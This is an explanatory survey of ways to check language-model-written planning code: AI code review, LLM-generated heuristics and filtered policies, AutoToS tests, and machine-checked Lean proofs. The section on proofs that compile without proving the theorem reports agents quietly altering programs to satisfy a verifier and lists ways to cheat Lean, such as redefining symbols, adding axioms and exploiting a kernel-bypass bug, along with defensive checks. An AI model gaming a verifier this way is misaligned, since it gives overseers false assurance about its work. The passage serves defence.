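The results are much worse for code that has already passed its tests. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) had three Claude 5.5 models review 90 changes that AI agents had made to Django, a large Python web framework. All the changes had passed a benchmark's tests, but 55 were wrong by a stricter standard. At the low effort setting, the models accepted 65% to 78% of the wrong changes. At the high setting, they still accepted 45% to 51%, even though they could run the code and write their own tests. Shen and Zhang work for a company with its own AI review tool, but these results are unfavorable to such tools.

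Some of these errors are open to dispute, because for 32 of the 55 wrong changes the written request may not have asked for the behaviour that the stricter tests check. The rest of the gap between the two studies probably has several causes. Farrag's buggy programs fail their tests, while the Django changes had passed theirs, and passing tests tends to rule out the most obvious bugs. Django is also far larger than Farrag's short programs. A planning program that has passed its training tests is similar in length to Farrag's programs but has survived testing, as the Django changes had, so neither study's error rate applies to it directly.

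A reviewer also has to know what the program is supposed to handle. In very small experiments, *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) found that models caught textbook errors, such as a loop that stops one step too early. For bugs that broke an unwritten rule of the subject area, the detection rate ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the function. In one case, all five reviews missed an incorrect interpolation method, objected to something else and declared the code correct. Similarly, a model reviewing the Gripper program can't determine whether ignoring held balls is a mistake unless someone tells it that tasks may start that way.

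Models may also be better at finding some kinds of bug than others. In *PROBE* (2026), coding agents reported relatively many local faults, such as wrong arithmetic or comparisons. The bugs human maintainers had fixed more often involved incomplete handling of inputs, the kind of fault in the Gripper program. Maintainers may also learn about such faults from users, so this doesn't necessarily mean people are better at spotting them by reading.

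One suitable task and a validator are enough to test an objection to a planning program, so false alarms waste little effort. An approval is much harder to check because it doesn't point to any particular task. A second model is therefore more useful for suggesting tests than for deciding whether a program is safe to use. Farrag tested objections this way when the models rejected supposedly correct programs, and the counterexamples exposed defects in 79 programs that had passed the strongest public tests available.

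## Using the program to guide a search that guarantees the plan

Neither testing nor reading reliably finds every fault in a program, so another approach is to limit the harm faults can do by using the program for a smaller part of the planning. Ordinary planning software searches through the states of a task and needs guidance on which to try first. If the model's program provides only this guidance and the formal rules determine everything else, a mistake in the program can waste time but can't put an impossible action into the plan.

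### What the search takes care of

A common method is greedy best-first search. It keeps a list of states to examine, which at first contains only the starting state, and repeats three steps:

1. Take the state with the lowest heuristic value off the list.
2. Work out every action that the rules allow in this state, and the state that each action leads to.
3. If one of these states satisfies the goal, return the actions that led to it. Otherwise, add the states that are new to the list.

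Suppose a model writes a Ferry heuristic with a sign error, so that states score better the more cars are in the wrong place. The search will then favor moves that carry cars away from their destinations. But it will still board a car only when the ferry is empty and stop only when the goal holds, so any plan it returns is valid.

The search is also complete if the number of states is finite, because the planner eventually examines every state on the list. For this to hold, the model's code must finish without crashing, leave the planner's own data unchanged, and not return an infinite value for a state from which the goal is still reachable. Planners usually discard states with infinite values, so Chen, Zenn and colleagues (2025) replace those values with a large number in *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning*.

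The search can take a very long time to find a plan, though. A Ferry task with 10 places and 20 cars has about 3 × 10²¹ states, and examining all of them at a million per second would take almost 100 million years. So the quality of the heuristic largely determines whether the user gets a plan in practice, though it doesn't affect whether that plan is valid.

How much a mistake matters depends on which part of the search the model writes:

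| What the model writes | What the formal rules still decide | What a mistake can cause |
|---|---|---|
| A heuristic | Which actions are possible and when the goal holds | A slow search, perhaps with no plan before the time limit |
| A policy that may pick only possible actions | The same | Detours, endless loops or dead ends |
| The functions that list possible actions and recognise the goal | Nothing | Invalid plans or missed solutions |

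Another advantage of heuristics and policies over planning programs is that tests can expose missing cases more easily. DeepSeek's Gripper program reads the starting state once, and it passed its tests even though it has no code for balls the robot is already holding. A heuristic must also evaluate later states, and in Gripper many of those have a ball in a gripper, so a heuristic that crashed on held balls would fail on its first training task.

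### Choosing the best of 25 heuristics

In *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) asked a language model to write 25 heuristics in Python for each domain. They ran all 25 on training tasks with greedy best-first search and kept the best for each domain. They then tested these on 720 larger tasks from eight domains of the 2023 International Planning Competition.

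With heuristics written by DeepSeek-R1, a planner written in Python solved 373 tasks. With FF, a standard heuristic that works in any domain, the same planner solved 243, and a much faster planner written in C++ solved 295. FF estimates distances as if facts, once true, never became false. Language models that wrote the plans themselves solved between 48 and 202 tasks, according to Corrêa and colleagues' conference slides.

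The results varied a lot by domain. DeepSeek-R1's heuristics solved all 90 tasks in Miconic but only four in Floortile, where robots paint a grid of tiles and can get trapped by the tiles they have painted. Pereira and colleagues later repeated the procedure in ten domains with a newer model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. Its heuristics did better, solving 449 of the 720 tasks in the original eight domains.

Not every experiment favours the model's heuristics. Chen and colleagues generated ten heuristics per domain with each of three models, and the selected ones solved 397 of 900 tasks, compared with 430 for the traditional heuristic FF. They used different models and different planning software, and Python heuristics are slow to evaluate, so the lower total doesn't show that the model's heuristics guided the search less well. It still matters to users, who care about how many tasks are solved.

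As with planning programs, the best of 25 heuristics may have done well on the training tasks by luck. This matters less here, since such a heuristic only makes later searches slower.

### Policies that can pick only possible actions

Chen and colleagues also had the models write policies, which choose the next action directly. In each state, the planner lists the actions that the rules allow, and the policy picks one. If the policy crashes or returns something not on the list, the planner picks a listed action at random. The planner repeats this until it reaches the goal, has no allowed actions left or runs out of time.

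Any plan this procedure returns is valid, because each action was possible when it was applied and the procedure returns a plan only if it reaches the goal. A validator would make the same checks afterwards, but it could only reject a faulty plan, whereas the filter replaces an impossible action and continues. This is useful because impossible actions were the most common error in Stein and colleagues' planning programs. However, a random replacement may not help reach the goal, and in Sokoban it could push a box into a corner, where it would be permanently stuck.

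The policies solved 563 of 900 test tasks within 30 minutes each, slightly more than the 557 that the conventional planner LAMA solved. They solved every task in six domains, including Ferry, Satellite and Transport, but only 11 of 90 in Childsnack, 12 in Rovers, and none in Floortile or Sokoban. Chen and colleagues say the policies did poorly in domains the model didn't understand how to solve.

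A filtered policy is sound but not complete. It can, for example, shuttle an empty ferry between two places until it reaches the time limit. Its plans can also be inefficient. Some of the Transport plans were up to 100 times worse than LAMA's, and the policies sometimes randomly picked unnecessary actions that undid earlier ones.

Combining a policy with a search restores completeness, the guarantee of eventually finding a plan. Chen and colleagues' search alternates between the states with the lowest heuristic values and the states that the policy recommends. It solved 424 tasks, more than the heuristics alone (397) but far fewer than the policies alone. The best result, 630 tasks, came from choosing between the policy and the combined search separately for each domain, based on their training scores. That system gives up completeness wherever it picks the policy, but it solved over 200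 more tasks than the complete one, and the guarantee is of little use if the user stops the search after half an hour.

### When the model writes the rules as well

Heuristics and filtered policies both need formal rules, but many problems are described only in words. In *Thought of Search*, Katz, Kokel and colleagues (2024) had the language model write the rules as code. A successor function takes a state and returns every possible action with the state it leads to, and a goal test checks whether a state satisfies the goal. An ordinary search algorithm then uses both to find a plan. This approach solved all the tasks in four collections with only a few model calls, while the methods they compared it with needed hundreds of thousands of calls and were less accurate. However, an expert had to review the code with the model and point out mistakes.

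Cao, Katz and colleagues, in *Automating Thought of Search*, replaced the expert's feedback with automatic tests in a system called AutoToS. They define what the tests are looking for. Let *f*(*s*, *a*) be the state that action *a* really leads to from state *s*. The successor function succ is sound if it returns only real steps, and complete if it returns all of them:

- sound: succ(*s*) ⊆ {(*a*, *f*(*s*, *a*))} for every state *s*
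- complete: succ(*s*) ⊇ {(*a*, *f*(*s*, *a*))} for every state *s*

Here *a* is any action possible in *s*. A goal test is sound if it rejects every state that isn't a goal, and complete if it accepts every state that is. If either function is unsound, the search can return an invalid plan. If either is incomplete, the search can miss solutions or report that a solvable task has no solution.

The 24 Game shows how the tests work. A player combines four numbers by arithmetic until only 24 is left, so a state is the list of remaining numbers. AutoToS tests the code in this order:

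1. The goal test has to accept [24] and reject states such as [24, 1], where one number is still left over.
2. A search runs on a few example tasks and checks the successor function at every step. The function must finish within a second and leave its input unchanged. Each new state must also pass a "partial soundness test", a quick check for obvious mistakes. In the 24 Game, it must have exactly one number fewer than the state before.
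3. The successor function has to return certain successors that are already known. From [6, 6, 6, 6], for example, these are [0, 6, 6], [1, 6, 6], [6, 6, 12] and [6, 6, 36].

After a failure, the model receives the input and the wrong or missing output, and must explain the mistake before correcting the code. Cao and colleagues allowed ten calls per function and repeated everything five times with each of five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. The table gives the lowest and highest average accuracy (the share of evaluation tasks solved) among the models.

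| Problem | Before any feedback | After passing all tests |
|---|---|---|
| 24 Game | 26–86% | 100% |
| PrOntoQA (logic puzzles) | 49–100% | 100% |
| Mini crosswords | 23–80% | 100% |
| Blocksworld | 0–100% | 79–100% |
| Sokoban | 0–76% | 73–97% |

These large improvements usually took between two and ten calls in total. The right-hand column somewhat overstates the results because it leaves out runs that never passed the tests. It also includes some code for Blocksworld and Sokoban that passed every test but still failed on other tasks.

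In one Sokoban case, Llama 3.1 70B wrote code that treated any square without a wall as free, even if a stone was on it. In a version of the experiment without the partial soundness test, this code passed all its tests and then scored zero. Checking that the player and the stones are all on different squares would have caught the mistake.

Several models made a subtler mistake in Blocksworld. Their code let the robot hand lift a block while it was already holding one, and the first block then vanished from the state. The partial soundness test checks that the number of uncovered blocks equals the number of blocks on the table. It can't detect the vanished block, because a block in the hand belongs to neither group. Feedback in later rounds often fixed the problem anyway.

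Cao and colleagues acknowledge that passing the tests guarantees neither soundness nor completeness, so they validate every solution. They use VAL for Blocksworld and Sokoban, but VAL needs the rules in PDDL, and a planner given those rules could have generated the successors itself. For a problem without formal rules, someone has to write a separate checker, which is easy for the 24 Game but may be hard for other problems. A checker also can't help with incompleteness, because when the search finds no solution there is nothing to check.

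In *Successor-Generator Planning with LLM-generated Heuristics* (2025), the successor function is part of the task description, written in Rust, and the model writes only the heuristic. Any plan the search finds is therefore valid according to the Rust code, even for problems that are difficult to express in PDDL, but someone still has to make sure that the code describes the real problem.

### Heuristics that lead straight to the goal

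Where formal rules exist, a heuristic is the safest thing for a model to write, and the remaining problem is getting a good one. Generating 25 heuristics and keeping the best is wasteful, because the model can't learn from a score what is wrong with any of them. Pereira and colleagues instead check whether a heuristic has a particular property and, if it doesn't, show the model a specific state where the property fails.

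The property concerns hill climbing, a much simpler method than greedy best-first search. Hill climbing moves from the current state to a successor with a lower heuristic value and never goes back, so it gets stuck if no successor has a lower value.

Call a step improving if it lowers the heuristic value. Let *S*↓ be the set of states that improving steps can reach from the starting state, leaving out goal states and states from which the goal is out of reach. A heuristic *h* is direct if every state *s* in *S*↓ has at least one successor *s*′ with

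*h*(*s*′) < *h*(*s*),

and every such *s*′ is either a goal state or also in *S*↓. Hill climbing with a direct heuristic always reaches the goal. The value falls at every step, so no state comes up twice. There are only finitely many states, so the climb has to end, and the goal is the only place where it can.

A Ferry task with one car is small enough to check by hand. There are three places, the ferry starts empty at A, and the car has to go from B to C. The table lists the relevant states with their values under three versions of a heuristic:

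| State | Ferry | Car | Actions lead to | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s0 (start) | A | B | s1, s2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| s1 | B | B | s0, s2, s3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| s2 | C | B | s0, s1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| s3 | B | aboard | s1, s4, s5 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| s4 | A | aboard | s3, s5, car ashore at A | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| s5 | C | aboard | s3, s4, goal | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| goal | C | C | | 0 | 0 | 0 |

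Version 1 counts 2 for a car ashore in the wrong place and 1 for a car aboard. It fails immediately because s0 and both of its successors have the value 2. The counterexample consists of these three states and their values. It shows that sailing to the car does not lower the heuristic's value.

Version 2 therefore adds 1 whenever the ferry isn't where it has to be next. The step from s0 to s1 now lowers the value from 3 to 2, but s1 is stuck because boarding leads to s3, which also has the value 2, and sailing away leads to a state with the value 3. Version 3 counts 3 for a car ashore in the wrong place. The values along the path s0, s1, s3, s5, goal are then 4, 3, 2, 1, 0, and the heuristic is direct for this task.

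A direct heuristic may still give wrong values to states off this path. Suppose version 3 gave the value 2 to the state in which the ferry has put the car ashore at A. No successor of that state would have a lower value, so hill climbing would get stuck there. But improving steps from s0 never lead there, so the heuristic would still be direct. It would not satisfy a stricter property that requires an improving step from every solvable state, even though the mistake never affects hill climbing from s0.

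### Repair from counterexamples

Pereira and colleagues built a loop that starts with an ordinary request for a heuristic, without mentioning the property. A script then follows every path of improving steps from the starting state of each training task. If it finds a state that has no successor with a lower value, it stops and sends Gemini 3.1 Pro the task, the state and all the values, along with the earlier heuristics and their failures. If an improving step leads to a state where no action is possible, the script also suggests giving that state an infinite value. Gemini gets up to ten attempts to repair the heuristic.

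In one Blocksworld run, with 99 training tasks of increasing difficulty, counterexamples became harder to find with each new heuristic. The first heuristic was direct on five tasks, then failed on a task with three blocks, in a state where the hand was holding a block and every way to put it down raised the value. The second heuristic got through 16 tasks and the third through 17. The fourth was direct on 73 and failed on a task with 22 blocks, in a state with a value of 38 where all 13 possible actions led to a value of 39. None of the three Blocksworld runs needed more than five heuristics, so the fifth presumably passed.

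The counterexample showed Gemini which state to look at and what had to change, whereas a coverage score would have shown only that the heuristic was slow on that task. In Satellite, the first heuristic estimated the work for each picture separately, although a satellite can power only one instrument at a time. The final heuristic treated each satellite's remaining jobs as a sequence, including the switches between instruments.

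In ten domains with three runs each, Gemini wrote 101 heuristics, or about 3.4 per run, compared with the fixed 25 of the earlier method. In five domains, at least one run succeeded with its first heuristic. Floortile and Sokoban needed eight or nine on average. Checking the heuristics took about 11 minutes per domain, while Corrêa and colleagues needed about 206 processor hours. The difference is mainly because the script abandons a heuristic at the first counterexample and doesn't run 25 searches on every task.

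Pereira and colleagues then tested the heuristics on 900 competition tasks, most of them much larger, with a limit of five minutes per task. The table compares these heuristics with the best-of-25 heuristics, which Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote. The figures for the direct heuristics are averages over three runs.

| Domain (90 tasks each) | Best of 25, greedy best-first search | Best of 25, hill climbing | Direct, hill climbing |
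|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 84 | 90 | 77.3 |
| Childsnack | 58 | 70 | 71.7 |
| Ferry | 67 | 71 | 72.3 |
| Floortile | 30 | 0 | 40.7 |
| Miconic | 83 | 7 | 90.0 |
| Rovers | 44 | 12 | 42.7 |
| Satellite | 57 | 60 | 55.7 |
| Sokoban | 30 | 0 | 30.0 |
| Spanner | 66 | 79 | 75.0 |
| Transport | 54 | 41 | 68.0 |
| Total | 573 | 430 | 623.3 |

The direct heuristics solved about 50 more tasks than the best-of-25 heuristics did with a full search, but they weren't better in every domain. In Blocksworld, the best-of-25 heuristic solved every task by hill climbing, although nobody had selected it for that. In Miconic, Floortile and Sokoban, however, the best-of-25 heuristics needed the search to escape states where hill climbing would have got stuck.

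To test whether the improvement came from the property or from repairs in general, Pereira and colleagues ran the same loop but told Gemini only which training task it had failed to solve in time and how many states the search had examined. The resulting heuristics solved 572.7 tasks with greedy best-first search, about the same as the best of 25, and only 412.3 with hill climbing. So the improvement seems to have come from the counterexamples.

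### One violation, and almost a third of the tasks unsolved

Three runs on 900 tasks gave 2,700 tests. Hill climbing found a plan in about 1,870 of them and got stuck in only one, in Floortile. Almost a third of the tests ended without a plan, nearly always because hill climbing was still searching when the five minutes ran out. This can happen because a direct heuristic guarantees that hill climbing will reach the goal, but not how long it will take.

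For example, suppose a plan has 1,000 steps and each state allows 400 actions. Hill climbing may then have to evaluate up to 400,000 states. At a thousandth of a second each, this takes 400 seconds, which is over the limit even though no step was wrong.

The heuristic can also be slow. A program that ran a complete search from every state and returned the exact distance to the goal would be direct, but too slow to use on large tasks. Theory gives some reason to expect this problem in Sokoban, where hill climbing never got stuck but solved only 30 of 90 tasks. Sokoban belongs to a class of problems that researchers don't expect any method to solve quickly in general. If a heuristic always points the right way, then either evaluating a state must take a long time or the plan must be long.

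The single violation also makes the heuristics look slightly more reliable than the tests can show. In tests that ran out of time, hill climbing might have got stuck later. Each test also followed only one path of improving steps, whereas directness has to hold for every such path. A completed test therefore shows that one path worked, which is what a user needs for that task, but doesn't confirm that the heuristic is direct.

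The check during training looks at all the paths, but only on small tasks and for at most 30 seconds per task. If the script finds no counterexample in that time, it counts the heuristic as direct on that task. This rule would pass even a heuristic too slow to finish any task. The test results show that this didn't generally happen, but the loop does little to encourage fast heuristics.

Hill climbing also lacks the completeness that made search attractive, but if it gets stuck, the user can easily switch to a greedy best-first search with the same heuristic. Going by the one case in 2,700, that would seldom be necessary. Running out of time is far more common, and switching to a slower method doesn't solve it.

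Pereira and colleagues acknowledge that their check doesn't certify a heuristic for unseen tasks, and suggest using a theorem prover to show that it is direct on a whole domain. In *LeanPlan*, Pereira, Corrêa and colleagues (2026) have since had a model write heuristics with machine-checked proofs, but these prove that the heuristic never overestimates the cost of reaching the goal, not that it is direct.

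## Proving that a program solves every task

The loop argument for the eight-line Ferry program is already a proof, but it is in English, so only a careful reader can check it. Even experts can miss an assumption, as happened with the Heavy programs. A computer can check a formal proof because every step follows fixed rules of logic, but someone first has to state formally what the program is supposed to achieve.

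### The completeness theorem

The theorem is this: for every starting state and goal that meet the validity constraints, each action in the program's plan is possible when its turn comes, and the goal holds at the end. The validity constraints define which tasks the program has to handle. If *P* is the program and *p* = *P*(*s*, *g*) is its plan for the starting state *s* and the goal *g*, then in symbols:

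∀*s* ∀*g*: ValidInit(*s*) ∧ ValidGoal(*s*, *g*) → Executable(*p*, *s*) ∧ Satisfied(*g*, run(*p*, *s*))

Here run(*p*, *s*) is the state after the whole plan has run. A validator checks the part after the arrow for a single plan, and the theorem extends it to infinitely many tasks. *SEVerA* (Banerjee, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a guarantee of the same form for AI agents, which are programs that call language models while they run.

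For the eight-line Ferry program, suitable constraints would be:

- ValidInit: the ferry is empty and at exactly one place, and every car is ashore at exactly one place.
- ValidGoal: the goal contains only facts of the form at(c, x), with at most one place for each car.

Under these constraints, the loop argument proves the theorem. Relaxing ValidInit to let a car start aboard makes the theorem false, even though the code is unchanged.

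The theorem also puts no limit on time or plan length. A program that tried every possible sequence of actions, shortest first, would be complete for any set of solvable tasks but too slow to be useful for most of them. If the constraints allow even one unsolvable task, the theorem is false for every program.

### Why no procedure can check every program

No procedure can take any planning program and always answer correctly whether it solves every Ferry task. If one existed, it could also be used to find out whether any other program ever finishes. Someone could put that program in front of the eight lines that solve Ferry and ask whether the combination solves every task. It does if the added program finishes, because the eight lines then run, and it doesn't if the added program runs forever, because the combination never returns a plan. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure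 can decide, for all programs, whether they finish.

Restricting programs to a very primitive language doesn't help much. *Applicability Conditions for Plans with Loops* (Srivastava, Immerman and Zilberstein, 2012) translates plans into "abacus programs", which have a few counters and only two kinds of instruction. One adds 1 to a counter. The other subtracts 1, or jumps elsewhere if the counter is already at zero. These instructions can express any computation, so Turing's result applies here too.

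None of this rules out proving that a particular program is complete, or finding a procedure that always gives an answer for some limited class of programs.

### Programs simple enough to check automatically

Srivastava and colleagues found one such class, programs whose loops have no inner loops or alternative paths. Each pass through such a loop changes every counter by a fixed amount, so if the first and last passes are possible, all the passes in between are too. This reduces the question to a few inequalities about the starting values.

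Imagine a truck program that takes exactly two packages on every trip. After *k* trips, *n* − 2*k* of the *n* packages are left, so the loop clears them all only if *n* is even. Tests with two, four and six packages would all pass, but the calculation shows at once that seven won't work. (The paper's own example, a program that halves a number, has the same arithmetic.)

The method also works for some loops with alternative paths, as long as no counter has a net increase on one path and a net decrease on another. Without that condition, a single loop with enough alternative paths can simulate any abacus program, and the question becomes undecidable again.

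In some cases, a finite number of tests can prove that a program solves every task. Hu and Levesque, in *A Correctness Result for Reasoning about One-Dimensional Planning Problems*, proved that finite means are enough to verify plans for a class of infinite problems. Hu and De Giacomo, in *Generalized Planning*, give an example in which a robot has to reach cell B at the end of a corridor. It can move left or right, and it can observe only whether it is at B. The plan is to keep moving right until it gets there. The problem is called "one-dimensional" because tasks differ only in the distance to B, which is a single whole number.

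Roughly, a finite number of tests is enough because the plan has only a few instructions and the robot encounters nothing new along the way. In a long corridor, the robot must eventually return to an instruction it has already used. From then on its behaviour repeats, so beyond a certain length, longer corridors only add repetitions.

Ordinary Python programs don't have this property, since they can count objects and behave differently depending on the number. Someone could write a Ferry program that solves every task with up to 1,000 cars and none with 1,001. For any finite set of test tasks, some program will pass them all and fail on the next size up.

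Fang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Verification of Linear Integer Planning Programs via Forgetting in LIAUPF*, check another restricted class, again with counters. In one of their problems, block x has *a* blocks on top of it, block y has *b* blocks on top of it, and the goal is to put x on y. The program is:

1. While *b* isn't zero, take a block off y's tower.
2. While *a* isn't zero, take a block off x's tower.
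3. Put x on y.

The method replaces each loop with its total effect. The first loop runs *b* times and leaves *b* at zero, and the second does the same for *a*. Putting x on y requires *a* and *b* to be zero and x not to be on y already, so the program works for towers of any height. The theorem prover Z3 automates this reasoning.

A program-writing tool produced at least one program of the right form for 31 of the 47 problems tried. Every check took less than a second, including one for a program of length 541. The other 16 problems needed something that form doesn't allow, such as branches in Gripper or nested loops in Miconic.

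The tool had built each program from plans for two to five sample starting states. In the Hall-A problem, the programs built from two, three and four samples always finished and never attempted an impossible action, but they didn't always reach the goal. Only the program built from five samples was correct. Fitting the samples wasn't enough to make a program correct, and the proof attempt showed this without anyone having to guess which task would fail.

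Automatic proofs had made little progress on ordinary PDDL domains, though. Cui, Kuang and Liu (2023) developed a method that replaces a domain's detailed facts with a simpler description and proves that a plan for the simpler version works in the original. According to Stein and colleagues, the method had succeeded only in simple cases such as clearing a single block, Gripper, and Logistics with one vehicle.

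### Translating the rules into Lean

All of these methods get automatic answers by restricting the program. Stein and colleagues don't restrict the program's form, and instead have a language model look for a separate proof for each program. They use Lean, a programming language that is also a system for stating and checking proofs. Lean's kernel, the small program at its core, accepts a proof only if every step follows. The model can therefore use any method to find the proof, much as it can use any method to find a plan when VAL determines whether the plan is valid.

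The method first uses a Python script to translate a PDDL domain into Lean, without using a language model. The script numbers the objects and turns each kind of fact into a function that returns true or false. In Spanner, for example, "link" becomes a function that takes the numbers of two locations and returns true if the first leads to the second. In a goal, each fact must be true, must be false, or doesn't matter.

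The script turns every action into two functions, one that states the action's preconditions and one that computes the new state. It also writes two functions for whole plans, which determine whether all the actions are possible in turn and what state they lead to. The completeness theorem refers to these functions, which together amount to a validator in Lean.

The translation from PDDL to Lean must not change the meaning of the rules. Stein and colleagues argue that applying an action in PDDL and then translating the resulting state gives the same result as translating first and then applying the action in Lean. Repeating this argument for each action extends it to whole plans, so a plan that works in Lean also works in PDDL. But they make this argument only on paper, and Lean's kernel doesn't check the Python script that does the translation. A user who worries about a bug in the script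 can still run VAL on every plan. The script also handles only part of PDDL. It allows conditions joined by "and", including negated ones, but not action costs.

### The constraints for Spanner

PDDL cannot express validity constraints, so people have to write them in Lean. To do so, Stein and colleagues consulted the instance generators, example tasks, domain descriptions and PDDL files.

In Spanner, a man walks along a one-way path from a shed to a gate, picking up spanners, and tightens the nuts at the gate. Each spanner works only once. These are some of the constraints, in plain words:

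| Constraint | Type |
|---|---|
| There are at least as many spanners as nuts | Starting state |
| Links connect only locations | Starting state |
| No location leads back to itself, through any number of links | Starting state |
| Every nut is loose | Starting state |
| Every nut has to be tightened | Goal |

The rule against loops in the path would be awkward to write in a simpler logic because it has to cover chains of links of every length. In Lean, people can define "reachable through links" once and then require that no location be reachable from itself.

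People also supply invariants, facts that stay true after any action, such as that every nut is either tightened or loose. The model could in principle work these out itself, but listing them saves it a lot of effort. For each action, the model must prove that the action keeps the invariants true, and it gets up to five tries to prove this for all the actions together.

### Writing the program and the proof

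GPT-5.6-Sol then receives the Lean version of the domain and a strategy in pseudocode, and writes the program in Lean. Lean has to accept the code, and VAL has to accept the plans the program produces for six small tasks. Ten of the 13 programs passed on the first attempt, and the other three needed one repair each. This isn't surprising, because the model started from strategies that Stein and colleagues had already checked.

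The Spanner program has 99 lines. At each location it picks up every usable spanner, then walks to the next location, and when there is no next location it tightens every loose nut with a spanner it hasn't used. With two intermediate locations, two spanners and two nuts, it needs seven actions:

walk, pick up, walk, pick up, walk, tighten, tighten.

The walking function has a counter that starts at the number of objects and goes down by one at every step, which would look odd in Python. Lean accepts an ordinary function for use in proofs only if it can establish that the function always finishes, and a counter that runs down to zero makes this obvious. The limit doesn't cut off any path without loops, since such a path can't have more locations than the task has objects. The program's termination is therefore settled before work on the main proof begins.

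In the basic version of the proof step, the model writes the whole proof at once. It receives the code, the invariants, and helper statements that a script has generated from the PDDL file, for example that walking never changes what the man is carrying. If Lean reports an error, the model receives the message and rewrites the whole proof, up to six times. This worked in seven domains.

In the remaining six domains, the model replied that the proof was too complicated to write in one go. For these, Stein and colleagues asked for a sketch listing all the smaller statements the proof needs, some of them unproved at first. A script adds the statements one by one. When Lean rejects one, the model repairs it or inserts another statement that it had overlooked, and everything Lean has already accepted stays in place. The attempt ends if the same statement fails six times in a row. The finished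 proof counts only if no statement is left unproved. This method produced finished proofs for five of the six domains.

| Domain | How the model wrote the proof | Model calls for the proof | Minutes for program and proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy | All at once | 3 | 9 |
| Ferry | All at once | 3 | 12 |
| Hiking | All at once | 2 | 12 |
| Delivery | All at once | 3 | 13 |
| Grippers | All at once | 3 | 13 |
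| Logistics | All at once | 3 | 20 |
| Satellite | All at once | 4 | 27 |
| Miconic | From a sketch | 11 | 25 |
| Blocksworld | From a sketch | 24 | 30 |
| Goldminer | From a sketch | 36 | 47 |
| Spanner | From a sketch | 36 | 49 |
| Rovers | From a sketch | 45 | 54 |
| Transport | No proof | – | – |

This goes well beyond the earlier automatic proofs. The Rovers result is probably the most interesting, because Rovers is the only one of the 13 domains where the researchers had not already confirmed an earlier program by reading it. Rovers was also one of Gemini 3.1 Pro's weakest domains in per-task planning.

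The times cover only the automatic part of the work. Stein and colleagues don't report how long people spent on constraints, invariants and strategies. Their choice of domains also helped them reach 12 out of 13. From the 17 domains in their earlier study, they dropped Gripper because it resembles Grippers, Beluga because language models struggle to find a strategy for it, and Minigrid and Visitall because it is hard to specify which of their tasks are solvable. The result is therefore good for domains with a known strategy and a clear set of solvable tasks, but a new domain may have neither.

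The Transport program passed its six tests and then solved every easy and medium task in a competition collection, but the model never found a proof. The program may well be complete. Failing to find a proof is only weak evidence against a program, because the proof may be long or the model may have searched badly. A user who needs a guarantee has to find a counterexample, try again with a better model, or rewrite the program so that it is easier to prove correct.

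### Proofs that compile without proving the theorem

A language model may find a way to make Lean accept a proof that doesn't prove anything. Banerjee and colleagues describe similar behaviour in agents asked to annotate a program so that a verifier would accept it. Some agents quietly changed the program itself, for example by giving a variable a different starting value.

Stein and colleagues consider three ways of cheating. The model could change the theorem, either openly or by redefining a symbol so that the same text means something weaker. It could add an axiom, which Lean accepts without proof, and derive the theorem from that. Or it could exploit a feature or a bug that lets code bypass the kernel. They use four checks against this:

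1. A script rejects code that changes how Lean interprets later code, such as custom notation.
2. The final file has to contain the completeness theorem exactly as the researchers wrote it.
3. The proof may depend only on Lean's standard axioms.
4. Lean rebuilds the whole file from scratch, and a standalone checker goes through it again.

The last check is warranted because such bugs have occurred. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes one in versions of Lean before 4.20.0, where a command for finding proof steps could report success even though the kernel had never checked the theorem in the normal way. At least three of the proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained to write Lean proofs, relied on this bug.

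### When the constraints are wrong

The four checks ensure that the model has proved the theorem as stated. The constraints determine whether it is the right theorem, and making them too strict has very different consequences from making them too loose.

If the constraints are too loose, they let in tasks that the program can't solve, and the theorem is false. For example, if someone forgets to require enough spanners for all the nuts, no proof exists, and after many failed attempts somebody will probably look for the reason. If the constraints are too strict, the proof still succeeds and may even be easier, but it covers fewer tasks than people think, and nothing in the process alerts them to this.

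In Spanner, the constraint that every nut must start loose is stricter than necessary, but this is harmless. The theorem doesn't cover tasks where some nuts start tight, but the program would also solve those, because it skips nuts that are already tight.

The program also never reads the goal, so it collects all the spanners and tightens all the nuts in every task. If a goal also required one spare spanner to stay where it is, the program would fail even though the task was solvable. Since Lean accepted the proof, the constraints must exclude such goals. Someone who knew only that the program had a completeness proof might not expect this restriction.

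The same question arises for a car that starts aboard the ferry. Stein and colleagues don't print their Ferry constraints, but they based them partly on the generator, which never puts a car aboard at the start, so the constraints probably exclude that case too. If so, a program proved correct under them could still crash when a car starts aboard, just like the eight-line program.

Every task has finitely many objects, so a user can run a short script to check whether a new task meets the proof's constraints before running the program. The proof applies to any task that meets them, and the user can turn to an ordinary planner for the rest.

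### How often formal statements are wrong

The best recent evidence on faulty statements comes from mathematics. Ammanamanchi and colleagues examined five collections of problems, with 13 variants in all, used to test how well language models write Lean proofs. Their automatic checks raised 4,833 warnings, 398 of which they could confirm mechanically. The same problem can appear in several variants, and 199 of the confirmed faults are axioms in a single collection, so these figures aren't error rates. They do show that people published and used these collections with many faults.

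Some of the faults came from differences between Lean and ordinary mathematics. With natural numbers in Lean, 2 − 3 is 0 and dividing by zero also gives 0, so a statement can look right to a mathematician but mean something else. Other statements lacked a condition that the original problem included.

Conditions that nothing can meet would be an especially serious fault in planning, because a theorem about all cases that meet them is automatically true and trivial to prove. An earlier version of a problem about repeating patterns had this fault. It required that no number smaller than *N* be a period of the pattern, but under the formal definition, 0 is a period of every pattern. Similarly, if the Ferry constraints required the ferry to be empty and also to have a car aboard, anyone could prove that a program which always returns an empty plan is complete. The remedy is to check that a range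 of real tasks meet the constraints before trusting a proof.

The study also found faults that made problems impossible to prove. The researchers picked 20 problems with confirmed faults of this kind, and two models solved none of them. After the researchers corrected the statements, one model solved three and the other solved two. Like constraints that are too loose, these faults wasted effort but didn't produce false assurance.

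An unexpectedly easy proof is a good reason to check that the formal statement matches the intended one. An AI system called Aristotle solved a formal version of the mathematician Paul Erdős's problem 124 that was weaker than Erdős had intended. Nobody had noticed the difference until the system found a trivial proof.

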